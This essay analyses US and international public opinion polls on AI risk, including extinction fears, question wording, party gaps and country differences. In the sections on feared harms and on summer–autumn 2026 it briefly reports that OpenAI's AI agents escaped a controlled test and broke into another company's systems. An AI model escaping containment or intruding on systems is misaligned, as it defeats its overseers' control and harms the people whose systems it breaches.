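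Timing and population also differ. The Argument polled registered voters in early summer, while the other three polled all adults in the autumn. Just before Politico's poll, an Anthropic researcher had resigned, warning that the company was gambling with people's lives, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for a slowdown. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll that The Straits Times covered, which ended on 20 September, 69% said they had followed the news that AI companies wanted to slow down. These four polls don't show how much of the gap is due to the news and how much to the word "likely".

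Quinnipiac's high total is partly due to the words *could potentially threaten*, since people can worry about a catastrophe they think improbable. Journalists also lose small words like these when they paraphrase. According to The Blaze, 17% believe that AI "will almost certainly destroy humanity", while Landymore writes that they are almost certain it "could" do so. Landymore's version is a much weaker claim, which many calm people would accept.

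Answers also depend on the time limit in the question. Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, asked 2,444 American adults in April 2023 about extinction from AI. About 9% thought it at least moderately likely within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. The questions behind the four 2026 figures set no time limit, so both respondents who expect trouble by 2030 and those who expect it in the next century may have answered "likely".

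In another format, people compare dangers. YouGov (2025) gave 1,128 citizens a list of possible causes of human extinction and let them pick up to three as the most likely. Nuclear war was picked by 55%, climate change by 34% and a pandemic by 26%. Someone who thinks extinction is practically impossible can still pick three causes, so these percentages show how people rank the dangers, not how probable they think each one is.

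*Artificial Intelligence: American Attitudes and Trends* (2019), by Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe of Oxford University, is the usual early baseline. It reports on a 2018 survey that asked 2,000 American adults what would follow if machines could do nearly all economically useful work better than the typical person. About a third expected harm, including 12% who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. That 12% is not directly comparable with Politico's 17% in 2026, because Zhang and Dafoe asked how good or bad a hypothetical technology would be, while Politico asked how great a risk AI poses.

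### Where the undecided go

Poll results depend heavily on whether respondents can avoid taking sides. In the September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% of 1,277 adults thought AI was having a negative effect on society and 11% a positive one. The other half were unsure or didn't answer. Three weeks later, in the ABC poll, 57% called AI bad for society and 42% called it good, leaving hardly anyone undecided. Ipsos did the fieldwork for both, so the difference is unlikely to come from its usual practices. If opinion stayed the same and people understood the two questions alike, about 31 of the 50 undecided points went to "good" and 18 to "bad". In that case, people without a firm view would be less negative about AI than those with one, and the Reuters figures, with about 3.5 pessimists for each optimist, would make the country look gloomier than it is.

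Middle options have the same effect on policy questions. When Politico asked people to choose between pausing AI development and continuing it, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% didn't know. Two weeks later, Quinnipiac offered four choices, and only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% wanted them to slow down. In CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults from the same month, very few people wanted to stop AI completely. Some people who choose a pause evidently prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one.

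This doesn't explain every contradiction. The Washington Times (2026) reported an NBC News poll from February and March in which 26% of registered voters viewed AI favourably and 46% negatively. Barrab (2026), in *Most American voters have favorable view of AI*, reported a July poll by HarrisX in which 56% of registered voters viewed it favourably and 36% unfavourably. That leaves 28% uncommitted in NBC's poll and 8% in HarrisX's. Even if all of NBC's uncommitted voters had been favourable, the total would have been only 54%, so something else differed, perhaps the panel or the earlier questions. HarrisX also asked whether AI could spare people repetitive tasks, and 72% agreed. If that question came first, it may have made respondents more favourable towards AI. Fox News acknowledges in the method note to *Voters say go slow on AI development* that the wording and order of questions can influence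 results.

Answers about feelings are just as sensitive to the format of the question. YouGov (2026) let 1,099 citizens tick any number of words for how they felt about advances in AI, and 47% ticked "concerned", while 54% ticked "cautious". *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (Lange and Rozen, 2026) reports that two months later 73% of Americans told Reuters/Ipsos they were worried about the growing use of AI. People have to be more worried to pick such a word from a list than to agree with it when an interviewer suggests it.

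### The same sentence, different audiences

Pollsters have put the CAIS statement, a single sentence about extinction, to several groups, which allows the opposite comparison. YouGov surveyed 1,001 voters for AIPI from 18 to 21 July 2023 (Axios, *Exclusive poll*, 2023), and 70% agreed with the statement (*86% of voters believe AI could accidentally cause a catastrophic event*). Rethink Priorities had found 59% agreement in another national poll that June. A year later, Hirabayashi and colleagues surveyed 326 students for their *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024), and about 40% agreed.

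The low Harvard figure is the easiest to explain. The respondents were students at one elite university, most of them regular chatbot users, and don't represent any larger population. They may also have met the counter-arguments, or objected to the word "global" or "priority" in the statement. The 11-point gap between the two national polls is harder to explain. Both had well over 900 respondents, so sampling error alone can't account for it. AIPI surveyed voters while Rethink Priorities surveyed all adults, and the questions around the statement differed. In AIPI's poll, 86% said that AI could accidentally cause a catastrophe and 76% that it could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. If respondents answered those questions first, doing so would have made them more likely to agree with the CAIS statement.

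Even when the wording was the same, national results differed by about 11 points. Polls can vary this much for reasons unrelated to wording, which is a reason to distrust any claim that depends on a difference of five or six points between firms.

Agreement is also easy to overinterpret. People tend to agree with statements that sound responsible, particularly when the questionnaire offers no opposing statement. They can also endorse any number of global priorities without having to choose between them. Someone may think extinction from AI very improbable and still agree that preventing it should be a global priority, just as they would want governments to track asteroids.

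In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of respondents had little or no trust in the heads of AI companies, several of whom signed the statement. Yet in Politico's poll, according to Landymore, only 26% thought these leaders were warning about extinction as a marketing stunt. So many Americans distrust these leaders without thinking their warnings are advertising. That makes sense if they think the companies are greedy or reckless, because a reckless company's admission of danger is believable.

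### What people fear more

The ABC poll is the best source for comparing dangers, because the same people rated all of them in the same way.

| Possible result of the growth of AI | Adults who see a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacks secure computer systems | 73% |
| Many jobs disappear | 65% |
| People lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Economic inequality grows | 54% |
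| Humans go extinct | 33% |

Hacking tops the list, and by October there was a real example. Over the summer OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a controlled test and broken into another company's systems. The third item, a slow loss of independence, is more surprising. Nearly twice as many people see a high risk of it as see a high risk of extinction, although campaigners and company heads talk far more about extinction. This loss of independence is closer to what happened to people's sense of direction once their phones could navigate than to the loss of control that AI researchers have in mind.

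Job loss is the danger people most readily connect with their own lives. Quinnipiac University (2026) found in March that 70% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of job opportunities. In June, Reuters/Ipsos asked 4,531 adults a more personal question, and half feared that AI could put someone in their household out of work.

People also worry more about humans misusing AI than about AI acting on its own. When Quinnipiac asked which worried respondents more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting on their own. Another 2% volunteered that neither would happen. CBS News found the same order without forcing a choice: most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. The forced choice hides the fact that most people evidently have both fears. Someone could therefore cite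 one question to claim that the public dismisses rogue AI, or another to claim that the public is obsessed with it.

### Why so little of this reaches the ballot

Most Americans see several high risks in AI, yet few rank it among the issues that matter most to them. In The Argument's figures, 6% of voters put AI in their top two issues. By a rough calculation, this group consists of about 2% of all voters who also called extinction likely and 4% who didn't. So about one in fourteen voters who called extinction likely put AI in their top two, compared with about one in eighteen of the rest.

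Rounding makes both fractions imprecise, but the gap between them is small. Voters who expect extinction seem barely more likely than others to treat AI as a leading issue. About two-thirds of the voters who do treat it as one are concerned about something other than extinction, probably jobs or data centres.

Part of the reason may be that people see the danger as lying outside their own lives. In an October 2025 survey of 2,519 adults, the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) found that 48.6% thought AI very or extremely risky for society, while 34.7% thought it that risky for the average American. The ABC poll showed a smaller gap, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 49% calling it bad for themselves. Extinction doesn't fit this pattern well, since it would kill everyone, and the voters who call it likely may not have considered that this includes them.

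The format of a question also affects the answers. The Los Angeles Times reported that about 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. Respondents rated each goal separately, so they could call them all important. When people have to pick two issues from all of politics, more of them choose prices, health care or immigration than AI.

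Jain and his colleagues at The Argument think this could change quickly. He compares AI to abortion before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022. Polls showed beforehand that ending *Roe* was unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans. He sees an early sign in voters' views on automation. They oppose banning it in most industries but make exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. The comparison is reasonable up to a point, but Americans had argued about abortion for fifty years and knew what they thought. Polls can understate the strength of an opinion only if people already hold it, and many may have no settled opinion about AI.

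### Who worries more

In many surveys, women are warier of AI than men. In the Fox News poll of December 2025, women were more likely than men to support a slow and careful approach. For *Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (2026), Beatrice Magistro and colleagues surveyed about 3,000 people in the United States and Canada and traced the gap to two causes. Women were on average more averse to risk, preferring a sure thing to a gamble with the same expected value. They also more often hold jobs that AI threatens and less often hold jobs in which it makes a worker more valuable.

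Magistro and colleagues tested the part about risk with an experiment that varied how certain it was that a company's use of AI would create more jobs than it destroyed. When a net gain in jobs was certain, women supported the use of AI about as much as men did. As the gain became less certain, women's support fell faster than men's. This is good evidence that uncertainty causes much of the gap, at least for jobs.

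Magistro's explanation may only partly account for who fears extinction. An aversion to gambles should carry over, because building a technology that might kill everyone is a gamble. Exposure at work should not, because extinction would kill people in every occupation. If exposure matters as much as the study suggests, the gap between men and women should be narrower on extinction than on job loss. Kahan's account of the white male effect offers a competing explanation, in which the gap comes from a group of unusually relaxed men rather than a general difference between the sexes. A survey that measured both worldview and attitude to risk could distinguish between the two explanations.

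Young adults are the other worried group. In the ABC poll, 65% of people under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 or more, and AP-NORC also found that people under 30 were more concerned than those over 60. Yet young people use AI most. In the Fox News poll, voters under 30 were three times as likely as those 65 and over to use it monthly. Familiarity has evidently not reassured them, perhaps because their careers are just beginning. Young voters were also much more likely than the oldest to expect AI to increase income inequality (54% vs. 33%).

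CBS News reported that views did not closely follow age or party, though Democrats are the more worried party in most of the other polls. Optimists and pessimists differed in whether they expected AI to take jobs, and those who did were also more pessimistic about everything else. This could mean that fear for one's livelihood spreads into fear of the technology, but people who simply dislike AI and expect the worst of it on every question would give the same answers.

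## Change over time and the division between parties

Wording alone can shift the share of Americans who fear extinction from AI by tens of points, so two differently worded polls cannot show whether that fear is growing. To measure change, pollsters have to ask the same kind of sample the same question again. The Pew Research Center did this with a question about whether AI in daily life makes people more concerned or more excited. According to TechRadar's *Over half of Americans are concerned about AI in daily life*, 31% of adults under 30 were more concerned in 2021 and 55% in 2026, while the share more excited fell from 25% to 11%. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that 41% of likely voters under 35 were more concerned when asked a similar question in June 2026. Comparing Pew's 2021 figure with the institute's would suggest that young people's concern had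 risen by ten points, but Pew's own figures show a rise of 24.

Answers to the same question in different years may not be comparable, because the technology it asks about can change. ChatGPT didn't exist in 2021, and a respondent asked then about AI in daily life may have thought of a voice assistant. Some of the rise since then could come from people whose tastes and fears haven't changed judging a different technology.

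A change in opinion that follows an event may have another cause. Suppose concern rises by three points in the month after a researcher resigns in protest. Concern may have been rising already, layoffs may have made the news in the same month, or the increase may be chance. To attribute the rise to the resignation, a pollster would need several earlier polls to establish the trend, and preferably a comparison with people who never heard about the resignation. Even that comparison is imperfect, since people who follow news about AI probably differ from those who don't in other ways.

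### Naming AI without a prompt

The longest series on extinction comes from the Existential Risk Observatory, an organisation concerned with public awareness of extinction risks. Since December 2022 it has asked Americans to list three events that could cause human extinction within the next 100 years, from most to least probable. The question doesn't mention AI. The Observatory counts people as aware if they list AI or something like it, including "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". It recruits 300 adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

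The share who named AI was 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% after the summer of 2026. With samples this small, two readings have to differ by roughly five to seven points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The last two rises are large enough, but the rise from 12% to 15% isn't. The share grew by a little over a point a month just after ChatGPT's release, by about 0.4 points a month from April 2023 to December 2025, and by about a point a month again in 2026.

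The 34% is almost the same as the 33% who saw a high risk of extinction in the ABC poll of October 2026, but the two figures measure different things. One person can list AI third, after nuclear war and climate change, and think all three extremely unlikely. Another can think AI poses a high risk but list three other dangers that came to mind first.

The Observatory puts little weight on the 34% alone because some participants give careless or contradictory answers. The trend is more trustworthy, provided that the people on Prolific haven't changed. They may have, because regular participants in paid online studies have probably seen many questions about AI by now, which could make them think of it sooner than other Americans would.

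### The summer and autumn of 2026

News of OpenAI's escaped agents came over the summer. In September, the Anthropic researcher resigned and Dario Amodei called for a slower pace. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceXAI agreed with Amodei, according to The Blaze. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence. He and Steve Bannon, a far-right former adviser to President Trump, headlined the same forum in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Trump called the warnings a "hoax". He met technology leaders at the White House in September and said they had signed a "constitution" to police themselves, The Pulse of NH reported.

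The table compares readings from 2026 with the most recent earlier ones.

| Answer | Earlier reading | Later reading | Larger than chance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names AI, unprompted, as a likely cause of extinction (Existential Risk Observatory) | 24%, December 2025 | 34%, after the summer of 2026 | Yes |
| AI will do more harm than good in day-to-day life (Quinnipiac University Poll) | 55%, March 2026 | 53%, September 2026 | No |
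| AI has a negative effect on society (Reuters/Ipsos, from The Straits Times) | 36%, August 2026 | 39%, September 2026 | Probably not |
| AI's effect on the US over ten years will be negative (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 41.9%, February–March 2026 | 39.5%, June–July 2026 | No |
| Opposes new data centres in the area (Annenberg Public Policy Center) | 48.9%, February–March 2026 | 60.6%, June–July 2026 | Yes |

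The Reuters/Ipsos figure for September was the highest since the series began in March. But if the August sample was about as large as September's, the difference between the two polls has a margin of error of about four points.

Opinion of AI in general had soured before the events of the summer, so those events cannot explain the change. The share of Americans who told Quinnipiac that AI would do them more harm than good rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Over the same period, the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, and the share expecting more good fell from 38% to 34%, so on balance the pessimists gained more from the undecided than from the optimists. The share who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% to 70%.

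Annenberg's is the best design for measuring change, because its researchers interviewed 1,241 of the same people in both waves. This removes the possibility that different kinds of people answered each time. Among those people, opposition to local data centres rose by 12.5 points, give or take about 3.5. The interviews ended on 19 July. Had the second round taken place in October, the rise would have looked like a response to the September warnings. (Interviewing people twice has a drawback too, because someone who answers questions about data centres in February may pay more attention to them afterwards.)

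A stable total can also hide changes in individual answers. Annenberg measured how closely each person's two answers matched, on a scale where 1 means that everyone kept the same position relative to everyone else. The figure was 0.64 for the expected effect of AI on the country, so many people changed their answers within four months, in directions that largely cancelled out. Some of them probably answered carelessly, and others had no firm opinion to begin with.

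Awareness of AI as an extinction risk rose in 2026 while the general verdict on AI barely moved, possibly because the news gave people who already disliked AI another reason to dislike it. Someone who expected to lose work to a chatbot in March would have told Quinnipiac "more harm" then and again in September, but might have added AI to a list of extinction risks only after reading about escaped agents. The question about day-to-day life is also poorly suited to measuring fear of extinction. The Observatory's rise may also be partly due to a change in who uses Prolific. The Observatory has no reading from June, so we can't tell how much of its ten-point rise came before the summer.

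### Two polls and a party gap

Two polls from the autumn of 2026 give different impressions of how divided the parties are on AI risk. In Politico's September poll, 17% of people on the right and 17% on the left thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity. In the ABC poll a month later, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

In Politico's poll, the left and right match only on the most extreme answer. Another 26% of the left and 17% of the right saw a "significant" risk, bringing the totals to 43% and 34%. Adding those who saw a "moderate" risk brings them to 72% and 61%. The gap is therefore zero, nine or eleven points, depending on which answers are counted, and ABC's "high" doesn't exactly match any of these cut-offs. The polls also grouped people differently. Politico sorted people by their vote in the 2024 presidential election, which leaves out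 nonvoters, while ABC compared Democrats with Republicans.

The difference between a nine-point gap and a 16-point gap could also be due to chance. If each side had about 700 respondents, the gap between the parties would have a margin of error of about five points in either poll, and the difference between the two gaps would have a margin of about seven.

The share of Republicans who chose the stronger answers fell from 34% to 24%, while the share of Democrats fell only from 43% to 40%. Trump's dismissal of the warnings may have persuaded his supporters, but the change of wording could have produced the same pattern. Pollsters could test his influence by asking the same question before and after he spoke and reporting the answers by party. It would also help to separate Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement from other Republicans, since The Pulse of NH reports that 80% of MAGA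 Republicans and 49% of the others approve of how he handles AI.

### How the parties changed places

Republicans used to be more afraid of AI than Democrats. In May 2023 Reuters/Ipsos surveyed 4,415 adults, and Gizmodo's *70% of Trump Voters Think AI Threatens Humanity, Poll Finds* reports that 70% of people who had voted for Trump in 2020 thought AI threatened humanity, compared with 60% of Biden voters. That question also differs from the 2026 ones, but a change of wording is more likely to change the size of a gap than to reverse it.

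Repeated questions also suggest that Democrats and liberals have become more worried about AI. In YouGov's series, concern about AI ending humanity rose among liberals but not among conservatives. The Associated Press found that the share of Democrats highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment rose from about half in 2025 to about two-thirds in 2026, compared with about four in ten Republicans that year. In the yearly company reputation scores that Axios (2026) publishes with the pollster Harris, OpenAI scored one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026. The gap also widened for Nvidia, Meta and X. The split was already visible in April 2026, when a poll covered in Fox News' *Meta’s $600B AI investment could reshape jobs and America's workforce* found that 53% of Republican voters viewed AI favourably and 61% of Democrats viewed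 it unfavourably. Independents were the most negative, with 64% viewing it unfavourably.

Opposition to data centres did not follow this pattern. Between Annenberg's two survey waves, it rose from 57% to 69% among Democrats and from 39% to 54% among Republicans, so the gap between the parties narrowed slightly.

The change of president may explain part of the reversal. People may fear a powerful technology more when they distrust the government that oversees it. If so, Republicans should also have become calmer after Trump took office in January 2025, yet YouGov found no fall in concern among conservatives. Cultural cognition offers another explanation, that people learned which side their friends and leaders were on. A Republican president met the industry's leaders and championed it, which gave Democrats reason to see it as belonging to the other side. Both explanations predict a growing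 gap from 2025 on. Their predictions would differ under a Democratic president who favoured fast development. If concern depends on distrust of the government, Democrats would then become calmer but Republicans would not.

### Where the parties still agree

The AI Policy Institute, which favours caution, calls the differences between the parties "negligible", and on its main safety questions they differ by only one to six points. In the October AP-NORC poll, described in Daily Sabah's *Americans across party lines want AI kept under human control*, most people in both parties wanted the government to keep AI under human control. But the parties differ sharply on other questions.

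| Answer | Source | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 85% | 84% |
| The most powerful AI should have a guaranteed off switch | AI Policy Institute | 88% | 83% |
| Very or somewhat concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 89% | 78% |
| High risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% |
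| Very concerned about AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 49% | 28% |
| AI is developing too fast | Daily Sabah | about 75% | about 50% |
| The government does too little to regulate AI | Quinnipiac University Poll, March | 88% | 59% |
| High risk of greater economic inequality | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% |

The two Quinnipiac rows on concern come from a single question, and counting only the strongest answer nearly doubles the gap between the parties. The parties mostly agree that AI is risky and that people should stay in control of it, but they disagree about how worried to be, how fast to go and how well the government is doing.

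Questions about control are easy to agree with because they mention no drawbacks, and hardly anyone opposes an off switch. When Politico offered a choice between pausing AI development and continuing it, 58% of the left and 44% of the right chose the pause. AP-NORC found Republicans more likely than Democrats to call growing the economy and competing with countries such as China highly important, and anyone who puts those goals first will see more to lose in a slowdown. The institute did pair many of its other proposals with an objection, and majorities of both parties still chose safety standards over no regulation. But it did not ask whether people would give up, for example, the lead over China in exchange for safety.

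The largest gap in the table, 30 points, is over inequality. This fits cultural theory's prediction that egalitarians will worry most about companies growing rich while workers lose out, although party is a poor substitute for a measure of worldview. The gap over extinction is only about half as large, which is also consistent with the theory's vague predictions about that risk.

### Beliefs about jobs and prices

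Sophie Borwein, Beatrice Magistro and three colleagues studied how such divisions might form for a 2026 article in *Public Opinion Quarterly*, first circulated as *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*. They examined people's causal beliefs about how AI would affect the economy and who would win or lose. YouGov gave their questionnaire to 6,056 Americans and Canadians. It covered consumer prices, product quality and jobs, including whether AI would help workers do their jobs or replace them (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*).

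Like Rafe and colleagues, the researchers used latent class analysis to sort respondents into four types. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, calls them Complementers, who expect AI to enhance human abilities; Substituters, who expect it to replace workers; Skeptics; and Uncertains. Accounts of the Skeptics differ. Magistro describes them as highly doubtful of AI's promised effects, but the summary of a follow-up project in the Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes them as lacking decisive views.

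These beliefs predicted which policies people wanted. Substituters favoured measures that delay job losses, such as taxes on automation, limits on immigration and heavy regulation of AI. Complementers favoured retraining and wage insurance, which tops up the pay of workers who have to take a lower-paid job. Borwein and colleagues also found that beliefs about AI already divided voters along party lines, and concluded that politicians could easily exploit the division.

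The conclusion is plausible, but the Substituters' list of policies makes it less clear which party would benefit. Americans usually associate taxes on automation with the left and limits on immigration with the right, so a politician from either side could court these voters. Sanders and Bannon shared a stage for much the same reason. A single survey also cannot show which view came first. People may want to limit immigration because they think AI will take jobs, or they may already believe the number of jobs is fixed and see both immigrants and machines as rivals.

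YouGov collected the study's answers in November 2023, when Joe Biden was president and Republicans were more frightened of AI than Democrats. The study therefore shows that beliefs about AI already differed by party in 2023, but those differences may have changed since.

More recent evidence suggests that party itself matters for how much people fear losing their jobs to AI. *The Politics of AI*, a National Bureau of Economic Research paper, reports that 30.1% of Democrats and 25% of Republicans used AI frequently in the first quarter of 2026. That gap became too small to distinguish from chance once the analysis took education into account, and it reversed among people in the same occupation and industry. However, neither education nor the kind of job explained the difference between the parties in fear of losing jobs to AI.

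Magistro plans to ask about these beliefs in four surveys of 2,000 people each over 18 months, partly to see whether the parties shift differently. With perhaps 700 Democrats and 700 Republicans in each survey, the gap between the parties would have to change by about seven points between surveys before Magistro could rule out chance.

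## Differences between countries

Countries differ more about AI than American parties do. In 2025, 50% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 16% of South Koreans. That gap is about twice as wide as the one between Democrats and Republicans on extinction risk. In most recent surveys, people in English-speaking countries are among the most worried, and people in China and Japan are among the least worried. But hardly any of these surveys asked about extinction, and some countries move from one end of the ranking to the other when the question changes.

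### What the largest surveys measured

In July and August 2025 the research firm GlobeScan surveyed 31,960 people online in 33 countries and territories. It asked them to rate possible global problems, including "the dangers of artificial intelligence", from "very serious" to "not at all serious". GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* gives the share of Generation Z, roughly people under 30, who chose "very serious".

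The Pew Research Center asks people whether they are more concerned or more excited about AI in daily life, or feel both equally. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports the answers of adults in 25 countries. Interviewers surveyed people by phone in Japan and most of Europe, and in person in India, Kenya and several other countries.

| Country | Gen Z who call AI's dangers "very serious" (GlobeScan) | Adults more concerned than excited (Poushter and colleagues) |
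|---|---|---|
| United States | 40% | 50% |
| Australia | 34% | 49% |
| United Kingdom | 30% | 39% |
| Canada | 27% | 45% |
| Italy | 13% | 50% |
| India | 40% | 19% |
| South Africa | 39% | 30% |
| South Korea | 21% | 16% |
| Japan | 12% | 28% |
| China | 13% | not surveyed |

The two surveys have 22 countries in common, and the correlation between their results is almost zero. Italy ties for first in Pew's ranking but is near the bottom of GlobeScan's, beside Japan. India ranks low in Pew's and high in GlobeScan's. The United States, Australia and the United Kingdom are above average in both surveys, and Japan and South Korea are below average in both, so the results for these five countries don't depend on one survey's question.

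The reversals could have several causes. GlobeScan's figures cover young people who answer online surveys, who in India probably differ a great deal from the average adult. Fewer than half of the Indians in Pew's survey had heard anything about AI, and about a quarter didn't answer the question about concern. The two surveys also classify mixed feelings differently. A young Indian who expects AI to bring both great benefits and great dangers would count as alarmed in GlobeScan's figures and as "equally concerned and excited" in Pew's.

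Newer surveys support the broad pattern. Gallup interviewed at least 1,000 people in each of 37 countries, and Damien Cave, in *Many countries are optimistic about AI, poll finds*, reports that over 90% of people in China and Vietnam thought AI would mostly make daily life better. Only 36% of Americans saw it as mostly helpful. The seven Western high-income countries in the poll dominated the list of the most concerned, and five of them were the United States, Britain, Ireland, Canada and New Zealand. (The others were the Netherlands and Malta, where English is an official language.)

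Gallup's *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026) reports that optimism outweighs concern. This finding depends partly on how Gallup sorted emotions. An average of 72% felt curious, happy or excited, and 41% felt worried, sad or angry. Counting curiosity as positive makes the balance look more positive, since people can be curious about something they dread.

Within the rich West, YouGov found that people in English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States) were typically more negative about AI than people in Denmark, France, Germany, Italy and Spain. GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a June 2026 survey of 18,000 people in 15 countries by the British firm Public First. People in the United States and Canada had the most negative view of AI's effect on society, followed by those in France, the United Kingdom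 and Germany. Nigerians were the most positive.

Europeans may be catching up with Americans in their concern about AI. Pew Research Center's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) reports that the share of people more concerned than excited about AI rose in one year by nine points in Sweden, eight in Poland and seven in the Netherlands. The American share was 52% in June 2026, about the same as a year earlier (Pew Research Center, 2026).

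### Less fear or more hope?

People in a country can worry relatively little about AI without being enthusiastic about it. In Pew's 2025 survey, 28% of Japanese adults were mainly concerned, 16% were mainly excited, and 55% felt both equally. Germany's figures were almost identical.

Ipsos asks about excitement and nervousness separately, so a person can report both. In Ipsos' *AI Monitor 2026* (2026), people in the Asia-Pacific countries were far more excited than Europeans about products and services that use AI (64% compared with 39%), but about as nervous (52% compared with 50%). North Americans were less excited (29%) and more nervous (65%) than either group. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) adds that excitement and nervousness are increasingly found in the same people.

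*Cultural Dimensions of AI Perception* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2024) summarises an older comparison by Sindermann and colleagues, which also found that Chinese participants accepted AI more readily than Germans but did not clearly fear it less. So a poll that asks whether AI does more good than harm can show a wide gap between two countries even if their people are equally afraid. The evidence on fear itself is mixed, though, because young Chinese people still ranked near the bottom on GlobeScan's question, which leaves out benefits.

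### Two closer studies of Chinese opinion

In April 2024, Corvino and Li (2024, *Survey*) questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking, China's two most prestigious universities. The students ranked misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) last among possible causes of human extinction, below nuclear war, natural disaster, climate change and pandemics. Rethink Priorities had found the same ranking among American adults a year earlier with an almost identical question, so the result does not by itself suggest that people in China are calmer about AI.

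Other answers do suggest a difference. About 17% of the students agreed that AI could eventually threaten the human race, while 64% disagreed. In a 2023 YouGov poll, 44% of Americans called extinction by AI very or somewhat likely. Only 35% of the students wanted a six-month pause in developing large AI systems, compared with 51% to 61% of Americans in 2023 polls.

On one question, however, the students in Corvino and Li's survey were more worried than American adults. The question used Rethink Priorities' wording and asked whether people worry in daily life about how AI might affect them. Among the students, 49% worried little or not at all, compared with 72% of American adults. When the students ranked the risks of AI, existential risk also received the second-highest number of first choices, after surveillance and loss of privacy.

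Students at two elite universities can't represent 1.4 billion people, and the American surveys used for comparison covered adults of all ages at an earlier date. It would be fairer to ask students at elite American universities the same questions in the same month.

Brauner and colleagues asked 60 people from China and 52 from Germany to rate 71 statements about what AI might do within ten years, from creating jobs to seeing humans as a threat. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each was, and how good or bad it was overall. On a scale from −100 to +100, the average overall rating was about +20 among Chinese participants and about −12 among Germans. The Chinese participants also saw less risk (3.5 against 18.4) and more benefit (21.5 against 7.1). However, the German participants rated AI destroying humanity the second least likely of the 71 statements.

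The researchers recruited participants through their own social networks, and a Chinese graduate student passed the survey link to friends, colleagues and family. Half the Germans were 25 or younger. Each person rated only 15 randomly chosen statements, so about 11 Germans and 12 or 13 Chinese rated each one, which makes the results for single statements very unreliable. The most striking result, that the Germans gave the worst possible score to AI knowing personal secrets while the Chinese were mildly positive, is based on ratings from about two dozen people.

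The two groups also filled in a standard questionnaire on attitudes to AI. Their positive attitudes were practically the same, and the difference in negative attitudes was not quite statistically significant. The study is a reasonable source of hypotheses, but not of estimates for either country.

### How a false difference can arise

Translation can affect how people answer multi-country surveys. Corvino and Li wanted to ask about "transformative AI", AI that would profoundly change society, but found no natural Chinese equivalent. They used a common phrase meaning "frontier AI", which suggests today's most advanced systems more than future effects on society. A question like Pew's needs two emotion words of equal strength in every language. If the local word for "concerned" sounds closer to "frightened", fewer people will choose it. Researchers often have one person translate the question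 and another translate it back, but this catches wrong words better than differences of tone.

Lau and Nugroho explain in *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* that experience of AI varies so much between countries that a question people find easy in one may confuse people in another.

People also use answer scales differently, and researchers who compare cultures have long suspected that Japanese respondents avoid the extreme options. Suppose 40% of people in each of two countries are equally alarmed by AI. If 90% of them answer "very serious" in one country and 30% do in the other, and the rest answer "somewhat serious", the countries score 36% and 12%, which is close to GlobeScan's figures for the United States and Japan. GlobeScan's ranking uses only the strongest answer, so it cannot show how much of the gap arises this way. Including the "somewhat serious" answers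 would help.

Young Indians tie for the most alarmed in GlobeScan's data, while India is among the most optimistic countries in Public First's. A habit of choosing strong answers could also explain some of this contrast, since it would make people look both very afraid and very hopeful.

Online samples exaggerate some differences between countries and hide others. Most adults in rich countries are online, but online panels in poorer countries reach people who are younger, wealthier and more urban than the population as a whole. Pew found that in several middle-income countries, people with more money and education were more likely to expect AI to eliminate jobs, mostly because poorer people were more likely to be unsure. An online survey in those countries would therefore overstate worry about jobs.

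Finally, people may avoid criticising what their government promotes. The students in Corvino and Li's study gave their WeChat IDs (accounts on China's main messaging service) to receive a small payment, and the researchers acknowledge that fear of the security services could have affected the answers. The 85% who wanted the government to regulate AI were agreeing with official policy. But the students also named surveillance as the AI risk that concerned them most, which people afraid of sensitive subjects would be unlikely to do.

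A 20-country study described below offers another check on whether Chinese respondents hide their fear of AI. Respondents reported how afraid they were of AI in certain jobs, and how afraid they thought most people in their country were. If Chinese respondents had hidden their own fear but reported other people's honestly, they would have rated other people's fear well above the average that respondents admitted to. But China had the smallest share of respondents who overestimated their compatriots' fear, at 51%, compared with 64% in Nigeria. This is weak evidence, because respondents may also have felt it was risky to describe the whole country as afraid, but it shows no sign of concealment.

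### Trust, prosperity and official optimism

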